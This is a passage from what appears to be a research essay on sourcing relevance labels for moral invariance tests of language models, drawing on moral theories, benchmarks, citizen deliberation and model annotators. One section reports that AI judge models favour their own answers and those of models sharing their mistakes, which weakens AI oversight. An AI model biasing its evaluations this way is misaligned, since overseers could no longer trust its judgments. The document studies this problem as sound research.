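| The hiker is his brother | Irrelevant if the grief is equal | Contested: he may favour family when he helps people, but not when he might kill them | Relevant: he could reasonably reject a duty to drown his brother | Relevant: a good brother has special loyalties |
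| The hiker is Danish, not Dutch, and the engineer is neither | Irrelevant: the loss is equal | Irrelevant: both have the same dignity | Irrelevant: both have the same complaint | Irrelevant: no virtue favours either |

Kantians disagree about whether the number of lives at stake should matter. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant wrote that people have a dignity and not a price, and some of his followers conclude that nobody can add lives together like sums of money. Others think the engineer respects everyone's equal dignity by saving as many people as he can.

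The contractualist column follows T. M. Scanlon. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he allowed only individuals to object to a principle, so no number of small complaints can outweigh one person's agony. But he argued that when everyone stands to lose the same amount, the number of people affected can break the tie, because otherwise an additional person's life would make no difference.

Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that an agent's intentions seldom decide whether an act is permissible, though they affect how we should judge the agent. A contractualist who agrees would change the label if the tester asked whether the engineer was to blame rather than whether the act was permissible. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick went further in *The Methods of Ethics*, proposing to count every foreseen consequence as intended.

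Kant wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that people may do more for those closest to them, but he was writing about help. If opening the gate is a permissible rescue of the camp, the engineer might decline for his brother's sake. If it is a forbidden killing, the family tie makes no difference, since a stranger has the same right not to be killed. Virtue ethicists have a clearer precedent in Aristotle, who wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that it is worse to refuse help to a brother than to a stranger. The distinction they draw between justice and charity in the third edit comes from Philippa Foot's essay *Euthanasia* (1977).

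All four dismiss only the last edit. They would presumably also dismiss the hiker's hair colour, or the order in which the text mentions the camp and the valley. But they might not agree about nationality if the engineer were Danish. The edit would then turn a foreigner into a compatriot, which a virtue ethicist who considers patriotism a virtue might call relevant.

The agreement also depends on which theories are in the table. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier derived morality from a bargain among people who gain by cooperating. Someone who accepts his theory might think the engineer owes less to foreigners he will never cooperate with.

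### Test sets built on theories

Hendrycks and his co-authors built the best-known early dataset of this kind, ETHICS, in 2020. It has more than 130,000 examples in separate parts on justice, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. The researchers used several theories partly because people support different ones, and they thought relying on only one would be "simplistic and arbitrary".

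The part on justice comes close to collecting relevance labels. Hendrycks and colleagues compare impartiality to invariance and give the example of a hiring algorithm that should ignore red hair. MTurk workers described how a character usually treats somebody, then wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable explanations for treating that person differently. An explanation counted as reasonable if annotators could easily imagine an ordinary, reasonable person giving it. Members of the public therefore supplied the labels for a question that came from the theory.

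In the utilitarian part, workers ranked pairs of events by how pleasant they would be for the person involved, such as learning of a cancer diagnosis on a birthday or on a wedding day. This task covers only one element of utilitarianism, because it doesn't require weighing one person's loss against another's gain. A model could therefore do well on it without being able to label any of the five edits. The best model at the time, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71% across the dataset's ordinary tests and 48% on the harder ones.

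A moral theory can supply a label without a survey. In one of the project's findings, a model trained on the utilitarian part gave a half-full cup a value of 0.2 and a half-empty one −1.7. A utilitarian can call this a mistake because both descriptions fit the same cup and changing the wording makes nobody better off.

*JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) followed the same method for a Japanese dataset of about 78,000 examples and reported the agreement for each part. Kappa was 0.78 for impartiality, which includes an item about asking a man to take the minutes because he is left-handed. It was also 0.78 for the duties that come with a role, 0.59 for virtues, and only 0.18 for utilitarianism. Takeshita and Rzepka suggest that workers judged the utilitarianism examples by their own ideas of wellbeing, which vary a great deal.

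One dataset left out the examples on which the workers labelling them disagreed, but a tester who derives labels from utilitarianism cannot avoid disagreement so easily. Two people who both accept the theory may still label an edit differently because they disagree about how much it affects somebody's life.

The companion set to *MoReBench* has 30 dilemmas for each of the four theories in the table and 30 for Gauthier's. Experts wrote the scoring criteria for each dilemma strictly within its theory. The models' average scores out of 100 were 65.9 for Kant's theory, 64.8 for act utilitarianism, 58.0 for virtue ethics and 56.7 for Gauthier's. Scores varied widely between some models. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7.

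The researchers interpret the averages as partiality towards Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, perhaps because academic writing discusses these theories so often. But each theory had its own dilemmas and criteria, and the Kantian ones may have been easier. If experts wrote criteria for all five theories on the same dilemmas, researchers could tell the two explanations apart and count how often the theories disagree about which features matter.

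### Applying a theory without endorsing it

Kierans and colleagues want researchers to separate predicting how a population would answer a moral question from answering it using a given moral theory. The second task requires a judgment and a justification that validly derives it from the theory's principles and the relevant features of the case. A model could match public opinion without any valid derivation, or reason validly from a theory that most people reject.

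The second task suggests a way to run invariance tests without deciding which theory is true. The tester could tell the model to reason as an act utilitarian and check that it ignores the family tie, then tell it to reason as a virtue ethicist and check that it takes the tie into account. A label would be wrong only if the tester had misapplied the theory. However, the result would show whether the model can follow instructions about ethics, not how it judges when nobody names a theory.

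Few resources exist for such tests. Kierans and colleagues reviewed representative benchmarks and found that none met all their criteria, which include a shared vocabulary for norms and a check on whether models identify relevant features.

The same team tried a first step in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026). They took arguments from encyclopedia articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and asked twelve models to recover the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses correct claims or adds wrong ones.

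Much of the difficulty came from the format. Five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with the prompts that suited each of them best. Removing the source text on questions about conclusions barely lowered scores and sometimes raised them, which suggests that the models already knew these standard arguments. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that success at this task would not show that a model can apply a theory to a new case.

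### Can a test stay neutral?

Reasonable people, including trained philosophers, disagree about which moral theory is true. If all the labels come from utilitarianism, a low score shows that a model's judgments are not utilitarian, which a Kantian might consider a good result. Marraffini and colleagues found that answers from most of the 15 models they tested strongly endorsed helping people impartially and strongly rejected harming some people to benefit a larger number. That combination matched neither the public's views nor any of the moral theories they compared. Such models would probably pass a utilitarian test on the edit to nationality but fail it on the edit to intention.

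*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) warns that choosing a theory for an AI system is also a value-laden decision that could marginalise other schools of thought. A tester can try to avoid the choice by using theory-neutral items, whose labels should hold whichever mainstream theory is true. With a similar aim, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring moral competence from structural conditions before anyone decides which values a system should have.

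Neutrality of this kind is rarely complete. The proposal draws on value pluralism, the view that there are several irreducible basic values, which utilitarians reject. In their study of added noise, Kilov and colleagues varied the moral content of their stories using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into categories such as care, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They chose it for its broad coverage and said they were not committed to its evolutionary claims. Even so, a utilitarian would give loyalty and sanctity no weight of their own, and a designer who relies on these categories may overlook a concern that fits none of them.

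The names of categories can also favor one moral theory over another. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, made three kinds of edit to dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. "Consequentialist" edits spelled out the benefits of breaking it, "emotional" edits vividly described the victims' suffering, and "relational" edits replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker. Across 22 models, most average shifts made rule-breaking 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. In a survey of 132 people, the relational edits had the largest effect, about 12 points.

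Sauter and Schirmer call all three dimensions morally relevant, although they do not claim that every shift is correct. But they designed the edits to leave the outcomes unchanged, so an act utilitarian could label all three irrelevant, including the "consequentialist" one, and count the same shifts as faults. The exception would be an edit that revealed something new about how much people would suffer.

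Some labels still need much weaker premises than others. Almost everyone accepts that it makes no moral difference whether the hikers are Dutch or Danish, but a whole school of philosophy denies that family ties matter in themselves. A designer can rely less on any one theory by keeping only labels that several theories support, but would then have to drop edits to intention and family ties. A tester who wants to keep those edits should name the theory in the results and report, for example, "departures from act utilitarianism" instead of "moral errors".

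### Weighting labels by confidence in each theory

Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty suggest a middle course. A tester who doesn't know which theory is true can give each one a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, with the credences adding up to 1. The probability that an edit is relevant is then

P(relevant) = Σ c(T) × P(relevant | T),

where c(T) is the credence in theory T, and P(relevant | T) is 1 if the edit is relevant under that theory, 0 if it is not, and something in between if its supporters disagree.

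Suppose one tester gives utilitarianism a credence of 0.4 and the other three theories 0.2 each. A second tester gives the Kantian view 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each. Both assign 0.5 to the contested Kantian cells and follow Scanlon in treating intention as irrelevant for a contractualist.

| Edit | First tester | Second tester |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hikers | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Intention | 0.4 | 0.6 |
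| Act or omission | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Brother | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Nationality | 0 | 0 |

If a model changes its answer on 10 intention pairs, the first tester expects 4 of the changes to be legitimate and counts the other 6 as faults. The second tester counts 4 faults. Both count every change on nationality as a fault.

Weighting labels is easier than weighting verdicts. To combine verdicts, the tester would need a common scale for comparing lost wellbeing under utilitarianism with broken duties under Kantianism, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Labels don't need such a scale because they record only whether a feature matters under a theory. The drawback is that a feature that barely matters under a theory gets the same weight as one that decides the case.

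A more serious objection is that the credences need a source too. If they come from the tester, the weighted labels just put numbers on the tester's moral views. The tester could instead use the share of philosophers who accept each theory, but a theory's popularity is not its probability of being true, and the shares depend on whom the survey includes and how it groups the theories. Asking the public or a panel of citizens for credences would raise the original question of whose judgment to trust again.

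Testers can at least publish scores for a range of credences. In the example, the nationality label stays at zero whatever credences a tester gives these four theories, while the intention label moves from below one half to above it. If two models swap ranks within that range, readers will know that the ranking depends on a choice between moral theories.

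## Letting citizens deliberate, and who has authority to decide

Publishing scores for a range of credences makes a tester's moral assumptions visible but gives nobody else a reason to accept them. Gabriel (2020) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that someone who spreads credence over several moral theories still has to convince people whose credences are different but also reasonable. Even a tester who had found the true moral theory would face this problem, because evidence and argument probably wouldn't persuade everyone else of it. Using the theory anyway would impose its values on people who reject them.

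A source can therefore be right about which features matter without being entitled to set the standard. This matters little when a researcher only wants to know how a model behaves, but much more if a regulator uses the test to decide which models courts may buy, because the labels then affect defendants who never agreed to them. Gabriel thinks legitimacy may not be a concern for less powerful AI, but that systems making decisions at a national or international scale may need public endorsement.

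### Four questions about authority

Gabriel's paper and later work suggest four questions to ask about any source of labels.

- Did the people affected choose the source, or does it at least represent them? For Gabriel, an argument can show that principles are justified, and a democratic process can show in addition that people have endorsed them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also favours principles that emerge from fair social deliberation and have active support.
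- Could everyone subject to the labels accept the reasons for them? *Beyond Preferences* (2026) takes this standard from the philosopher John Rawls and uses it to evaluate AI constitutions, the written principles that some developers use in training.
- Do the people setting the labels know enough? Gabriel notes that many people expect voting to improve group decisions, but he also warns that preferences often rest on limited information.
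- Can anyone challenge the labels and get them changed? Gabriel wants a process that can deal with widespread moral error, since past societies accepted serious injustices.

Each source discussed so far falls short on at least one of these questions. A survey can represent the public, but respondents usually answer without hearing any evidence, and their clicks don't show their reasons. Lawyers and philosophers know their subjects and can explain their answers, but the people affected didn't choose these experts. Statutes have the clearest authority, since voters can replace the legislators who passed them, but that authority ends at the border. Moral theories include reasons for their conclusions, but a Kantian cannot accept reasons that depend on utilitarian premises, and voters cannot amend a theory.

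### The case for deliberation

The organisers of a mini-public try to answer all four questions well by choosing citizens by lot and letting them question experts and each other. In the burglary case, participants might hear from a researcher who studies people raised in foster care and from a shopkeeper who has had two break-ins. Someone who first thought the burglar's childhood was irrelevant might change their mind, or keep the same view with a better reason for it. The group can publish its reasons with its labels, so a defendant who objects can argue against those reasons.

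The essay *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes a case where the public helped decide which features should count. The American system for allocating kidneys considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would add. Critics questioned whether it was fair to older people and whether it recognised differences in medical urgency. Many rounds of consultation with patients, experts and advocates led to a new algorithm that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but according to the essay the process took 20 years.

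Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the research on citizens' assemblies as mixed. Deliberation can bring opinions together or drive them apart, and it can lead to better or worse decisions.

### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on the best-known attempt to let the public write an AI constitution. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. Participants cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and suggestions they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

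They wanted statements with support from people who otherwise disagreed. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups, one about twice as large as the other, and each statement s got a score for "group-aware consensus":

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s).

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group agree with a statement. About 83% of all voters support it, but it would fail because its score is 0.57 and the cut-off was about 0.72.

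The researchers turned the successful statements into 75 principles and trained a model to prefer replies that fit them. They trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's constitution. The two models performed equally well on language and mathematics. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out information. This is encouraging, but Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the model followed its principles. Participants also didn't talk to each other, and the researchers suggest adding deliberation in future.

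### OpenAI's rankings and Stanford's polls

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. For *Collective alignment* (2025), its own researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec, but here too the participants worked alone.

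In a deliberative poll, as Democracy Technologies explains, organisers poll a random, representative sample, invite the same people to discuss the issues, and then poll them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the late 1980s. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) covers a poll of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on the principles that should guide chatbots. In Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, which five other companies joined, 503 people in India and the United States discussed how people should use AI agents and where they see the most value.

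A tester who needs relevance labels would learn more from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, because it concerned algorithms that make decisions about people. In October 2025, 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in a Colorado law on such algorithms. The lab compared the results with control groups, which helps separate the effect of deliberation from other changes in opinion. But the question of whether a law should regulate an algorithm is much broader than whether the algorithm may consider someone's childhood.

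### The Habermas machine

Tessler's team at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. People in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote a private opinion. One language model drafted statements for the whole group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The members then ranked the best drafts and criticised the winner, again in private, and the mediator wrote a revised version.

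Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, who had training and a financial incentive, 56% of the time. Groups also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to 4 in every 100 people switching to the larger side. In a separate experiment, people who read each other's opinions without mediation showed no such change.

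The team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. After deliberation, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. If labels for a sentencing test moved as much, a group could change its label for the burglar's years in foster care from irrelevant to relevant between its opening and final polls.

The study is good evidence that hearing other people's views through a mediator can change opinions, but it doesn't show that the later opinions are better. The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding, so the study doesn't test whether hearing evidence improves opinions, which is the other half of the argument for deliberation. The machine doesn't check facts either, so a group of misinformed people could agree on a misinformed statement.

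### From a principle to a label

To assign a relevance label, a tester needs to know whether a particular edit should be allowed to change a particular decision. All these projects dealt with more general questions. Huang's participants wrote principles, and Tessler's groups endorsed paragraphs about public policy. OpenAI began with particular replies but used people's rankings to revise general rules.

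One principle in the public constitution is that the model should choose the response that best fits "values of universal human equality and treating everyone equally well". The table shows how this principle applies to the four edits in the burglary case.

| Edit | One reading of the principle | Another reading | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same man should get the same sentence | None that differs | Irrelevant |
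| Ethnicity | Courts should ignore ethnicity | Courts may be more lenient to make up for unequal treatment elsewhere | Irrelevant to a harsher sentence; open for a lighter one |
| Sympathetic biography | The same crime deserves the same sentence | Courts should allow for a worse start in life | Open |
| Prior conviction | The same crime deserves the same sentence | Only people with the same record are in the same position | Open |

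The principle fully settles only the paraphrase case, which didn't need a public vote. Another principle in the constitution rejects racial discrimination, but people could still disagree about whether Canada's rule on Aboriginal offenders discriminates or remedies discrimination. As with Dwork's fairness condition, someone still has to decide which people are similar enough to be treated alike.

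The constitution's principles are also hard to apply to invariance tests, because each is used to choose between replies to the same prompt, whereas an invariance test compares replies to two different prompts. A model given only the Black burglar's case might rate a two-year sentence as fair and respectful, and nothing in the prompt shows that it would have given the white burglar one year.

Selecting statements for consensus probably makes vagueness more likely. The researchers began the vote with 21 example "seed statements", including that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and that it should correct historical injustices in its decisions. Either would have helped to label the ethnicity edit, but neither is in the final constitution. Almost everyone can vote for equality because each voter can interpret it differently. Gabriel quotes a similar criticism of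 AI ethics codes by Brent Mittelstadt, who warned that consensus on high-level principles can "hide deep political and normative disagreement". *Beyond Preferences* counts generality, a criterion it draws from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, among the merits of a constitution, and it may be one, but a tester needs something more specific.

Huang and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest asking participants to judge a model's behaviour in particular cases. *C3AI* (2025) cites related evidence that training assistants on a few general principles made them relatively harmless, but that specific principles gave finer control over their behaviour.

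Deliberating on every edit would take too long. In Tessler's groups, a round on one question took about 15 minutes. At that pace, a group would need just over 16 hours to cover the 65 attributes in JudiFair, the Chinese sentencing test, and 250 hours to cover 1,000 separate pairs.

It would be more practical for citizens to discuss perhaps twenty difficult edits and state the rule behind each label. Lawyers could then apply those rules to the remaining edits. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) also proposes combining public will with expert intelligence. Because experts may misread what the public meant, the citizens could then check a random sample of the results. OpenAI did not ask its participants whether the proposed changes to the Spec matched their intentions, and it lists this among the project's limitations.

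### Who sets the agenda?

Critics can object that organisers influence the outcome by choosing what people discuss. The equality principle in the table combines a seed statement with a participant's call to treat everyone equally well. Another principle, on human rights and discrimination, repeats a seed statement almost word for word. Both seed statements drew on the constitution Anthropic was already using, so the public was approving ideas that the developer had already adopted.

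Huang and colleagues reply that the seeds probably made little difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed things outside the project's scope. Voters could also reject seeds, and several seeds did not make it into the constitution. The votes are therefore reasonable evidence that participants endorsed the equality principles, but not that they would have proposed them unprompted.

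An organiser who writes the list of edits has similar power, because an edit missing from the list never gets a label. Letting participants add edits, as Polis users add statements, would limit that power. Publishing rejected suggestions, with the organiser's reasons, would also help.

### Whose citizens?

Most of these samples are small or come from one country. Huang's participants were all American, and the survey firm's tools did not let the researchers match them to the population by race, which is a weakness for any label about ethnicity. Tessler's participants were all British residents. OpenAI's came from more countries, but all of them could read English and about a third lived in the United States.

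A national sample is fine for a national decision, just as Colorado residents have a better claim than a worldwide panel to decide what a Colorado court's software may consider. But only 52 of them took part in the deliberation, so the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, even if they were a perfectly random sample. Fishkin describes a general conflict among mass participation, an equal voice for everyone and careful discussion. Several groups could deliberate separately on the same edits, which would enlarge the sample and show whether they reach the same labels.

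The relevant public is harder to define for a chatbot with users in many countries. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes plans to turn its Global Dialogues into a permanent source of public input in 2026. It also reports that the British and American AI safety institutes were among the partners that used the findings. Such a project could reveal which labels people in different countries share, but it couldn't settle whose answer should prevail where they differ.

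### Pressure from the group

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that a collective constitution amounts to a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' scores prevents a large group from passing a statement that a smaller one strongly opposes, but this protects only the groups that the software finds. If former prisoners made up 5% of each group and all of them rejected a statement, it could still score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

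In a discussion, people in a minority may also give way because they feel outnumbered. The best evidence on this comes from Tessler's study, where the majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%, so opinions moved more often towards the larger side. The machine's statements still reflected the minority view. On average 29% of a group held that view, and it had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques. People who saw more statements favouring the majority were no more likely to move towards it.

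Working in private probably reduced the pressure to please others. Participants could still infer from a group statement what the others thought, and in 30% of rounds they said they had moved closer to the group's opinion. The study cannot show how many found the arguments convincing and how many deferred to the group. A tester could collect private labels before and after discussion, ask for a reason for each change, and look for people who switched without giving one.

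Private mediation also reduces human contact. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation, and Tessler and colleagues concede that their method loses non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships. A juror may learn more from meeting someone raised in foster care than from reading a machine's summary of that person's views.

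### Who decides whether to adopt the result?

Companies paid for or organised most of these projects, and they can usually ignore the answers. OpenAI's internal review, for example, adopted some of the public's proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. A company keeps all its authority when it consults the public but chooses the questions and can reject the answers. The Living Library's *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects* introduces a paper by Malkin and Alnemr that examines who commissions such projects, what they may discuss and what comes of them.

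OpenAI argues in its defence that participants judged individual replies and could not see wider risks, such as someone using a permissive rule to manipulate people on a mass scale. This is a fair reason for a review, but not for the company to conduct it alone. OpenAI also published its data, so outsiders can look for public preferences that it passed over. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024), a governance director at Meta, makes a related case for her company. She says that Meta shares its results so that other companies, researchers and governments can benefit. Sharing results is useful, but it doesn't oblige Meta to act on them.

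The sponsor's veto is less of a problem for an invariance test than for a constitution, because only the developer can train a model on the public's principles, but anyone with access to the model can test it against the public's labels. A court system could pay for a deliberation, promise in advance to use the resulting labels, and refuse to buy a model that fails the test, even if the developer disagrees with the labels.

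## Letting language models label the features

At the pace of Tessler's groups, citizens would need 250 hours to discuss 1,000 pairs of cases. A language model could label the same pairs in minutes and cover far more edits than any panel has time for. It would also cost very little. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) cites an estimate that one survey costs the US federal government $65,000, and industry estimates that a mock jury costs between a few thousand dollars and $60,000. AI also already writes some of the answers in online surveys, so a tester who openly uses a model at least knows where the labels come from.

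### How well models agree with people

Language models agree well with people on clear cases. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 short cases from the ETHICS dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the majority's answer in 88–89% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.85. Two people agreed with each other 88% of the time, but this does not show that the models are as reliable as another person, because matching a majority is easier than matching an individual. If pairs among three people agree 88% of the time on yes-or-no questions, each person matches the majority about 94% of the time on average, partly because their own vote helps to form it.

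Language models may be better than people at noticing moral content. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) compared three models with nearly 700 people who had marked tweets, news passages and Reddit comments for concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. With no answer key, they estimated the right answers from patterns of agreement among annotators. By that standard, people missed 52.7% of the moral concerns and models missed 19.4%. Models more often found a concern where there was none (16.1% against 10.1%).

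Suppose relevance labels had the same error rates, and 200 of 1,000 edits were truly relevant. An average person would label about 825 edits irrelevant and be wrong on 105 of them, so the share of wrong labels in the invariance test, e, would be 12.8%. A model would label 710 edits irrelevant and be wrong on 39, so e would be 5.5%. The model's labels would therefore cause fewer false alarms, but they would also exclude 129 truly irrelevant edits instead of 81, and the test would miss any bias on those edits.

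However, spotting a moral concern in a text is easier than deciding whether a fact should affect a judgment. *Beyond Human Judgment* also conflicts with *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a study of moralising language that found that models rely strongly on surface cues, while people catch subtler cases.

### Agreement about relevance

Machidon and colleagues also asked for reasons, which brings their study closer to relevance labelling. In 100 of their cases, someone gives an excuse for not doing something. Annotators decided whether the excuse was reasonable and then chose one description: impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. In one case, a driver says he doesn't have to pay a toll because he stole the car. All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant, presumably because a thief owes the toll too, but every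 model chose "morally wrong".

Across these cases, people chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. A person and a model gave the same description in 54% of comparisons, compared with 63% for two people and 77% for two of the leading models. These figures may exaggerate the disagreement, because annotators could pick only one description, and stealing a car is both wrong and irrelevant to the toll. A tester can avoid this problem by asking only whether the feature is relevant.

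Arbel studied relevance less directly, by changing a feature and measuring whether judgments changed. He repeated, with twelve language models, an experiment in which people judged whether someone who caused an accident had been negligent. People were harsher by about 5 points on a 21-point scale when most others would have taken the precaution that person had skipped, and the cost of the precaution made little difference. The models, each playing a series of invented Americans, showed broadly the same pattern, but the shift was only 2.6 points even for the model closest to people. In another experiment, about whether someone who had been lied to had consented to a purchase, most of the nine models failed to reproduce the human pattern. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and newer ones may do better.

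A language model that identifies the features people use but underweights them could still supply relevance labels, because a label records only whether a feature matters. But such a label is a prediction of public opinion. Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that crowdsourcing the meaning of legal terms lacks democratic legitimacy, and that using language models to do it makes the problem obvious. Their objection also applies to surveys, though surveys at least let some members of the public take part.

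### The circularity problem

A model can label features reliably only if it can already tell which ones matter, and that is the ability the tester wants to measure. The tester has no reason to trust the labels without already knowing that models have this ability, which would make the test unnecessary. Kilov and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem and compare it to "having the students mark each other's homework".

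The test is fully circular if the tester takes the labels from the behaviour of the model being tested, as one might after reading Arbel. If every feature that shifts the model's judgments counts as relevant, the model can never fail, because failing means changing a judgment in response to an irrelevant feature.

If a model labels the features itself, we can test its verdicts against those labels. Like the philosophers who were swayed by the order of cases, a model might label ethnicity irrelevant and then recommend a longer sentence for the Black burglar. The test would detect that inconsistency, but not a mistake that affects both the labels and the verdicts.

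### How shared mistakes disappear

Using a different model as the annotator helps only if the two models make different mistakes. The table shows what happens in the burglary case when the annotator gets a label wrong.

| Annotator's mistake | Tested model makes the same mistake | Tested model gets it right |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the burglar's home address relevant | It is harsher on some addresses, but the tester has dropped that edit, so nobody notices | It ignores the address, and the dropped edit hides no fault |
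| Labels his prior conviction irrelevant | It ignores the conviction and passes | It responds to the conviction, and the test records a false alarm |

A shared mistake is invisible in both rows. The only visible symptom is the false alarm, which counts against the model that was right.

The earlier formula for the flip rate can include this effect. Let s be the share of mislabelled edits on which the tested model makes the annotator's mistake, and suppose that its answer flips on those edits as rarely as on harmless ones. Then

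observed flip rate = (1 − e)f + e[sf + (1 − s)r].

With the same illustrative figures (e = 0.2, f = 0.02, r = 0.8), a model that shares none of the annotator's mistakes scores 17.6%, one that shares half of them scores 9.8%, and one that shares them all scores 2%. The last model gets the best (lowest) score even though it ignores relevant facts in a fifth of the pairs. Ranking models this way would tend to favour those most like the annotator.

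### How often models make the same mistakes

Measurements from other tasks suggest that models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

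Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task that is closer to moral judgment because it has no clear right answer. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from a human rating correlated at about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since a single odd rating shifts both models' deviations in the same direction.

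On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine models from seven families amounted to about 2.2 independent votes on tests of inference between sentences. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people.

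None of these studies measured relevance labels. The closest evidence comes from Machidon's study, in which the leading models' descriptions of excuses resembled each other much more than they resembled people's. This shows that the models share tendencies, but not that those tendencies are mistaken.

Models that grade answers have a related problem, self-preference, which varies widely in size. *UDA* (2025) reports that, relative to other judges, some models underrated their own answers by up to 38% and others overrated them by up to 90%. A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each model's scores with separate reference judgments of quality. In medical evaluations, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that self-preference remained after several controls and that hiding which model had written an answer did little to reduce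 it.

The preference can extend to similar models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from a small model in its own family and 67% from a more accurate Llama model. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

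An annotator that only labels edits is not shown the tested model's answers, so it cannot favour them directly. But if a model also writes the edits, it is judging its own work when it labels them harmless.

### MORPH-1K

Kilov and colleagues tried to avoid the circularity with MORPH-1K, the benchmark of 1,000 short moral stories from their study of added noise. A fixed calculation compares the features a model lists with and without the noise, so no model has to judge the answers.

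Models wrote most of the test. Claude Opus 4.6 derived moral themes from a scored word list, and GPT-5.4 turned them into 4,532 stories, from which the researchers selected 1,000. They then instructed GPT-5.4 to create noisy versions by adding morally irrelevant details. They kept a noisy version only if its ratio of moral to non-moral words was lower than the original's. Two experts checked only 30 of these stories. Other noisy versions put one of Shaw's emotional stories or an unrelated chat history before the case.

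To compare the lists, the researchers used an embedding model, which converts text into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For each feature a in list A, they found the closest feature b in list B, and then they averaged the results:

similarity(A → B) = (1/|A|) Σₐ max_b cos(a, b),

where |A| is the number of features in A, and cos(a, b) is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They also compared lists from 500 pairs of unrelated stories, which gave each model a floor of between 0.57 and 0.69. With noise added, the eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. A much smaller model, included as a check, fell to the floor or below it in several conditions, so the measure can detect severe failures.

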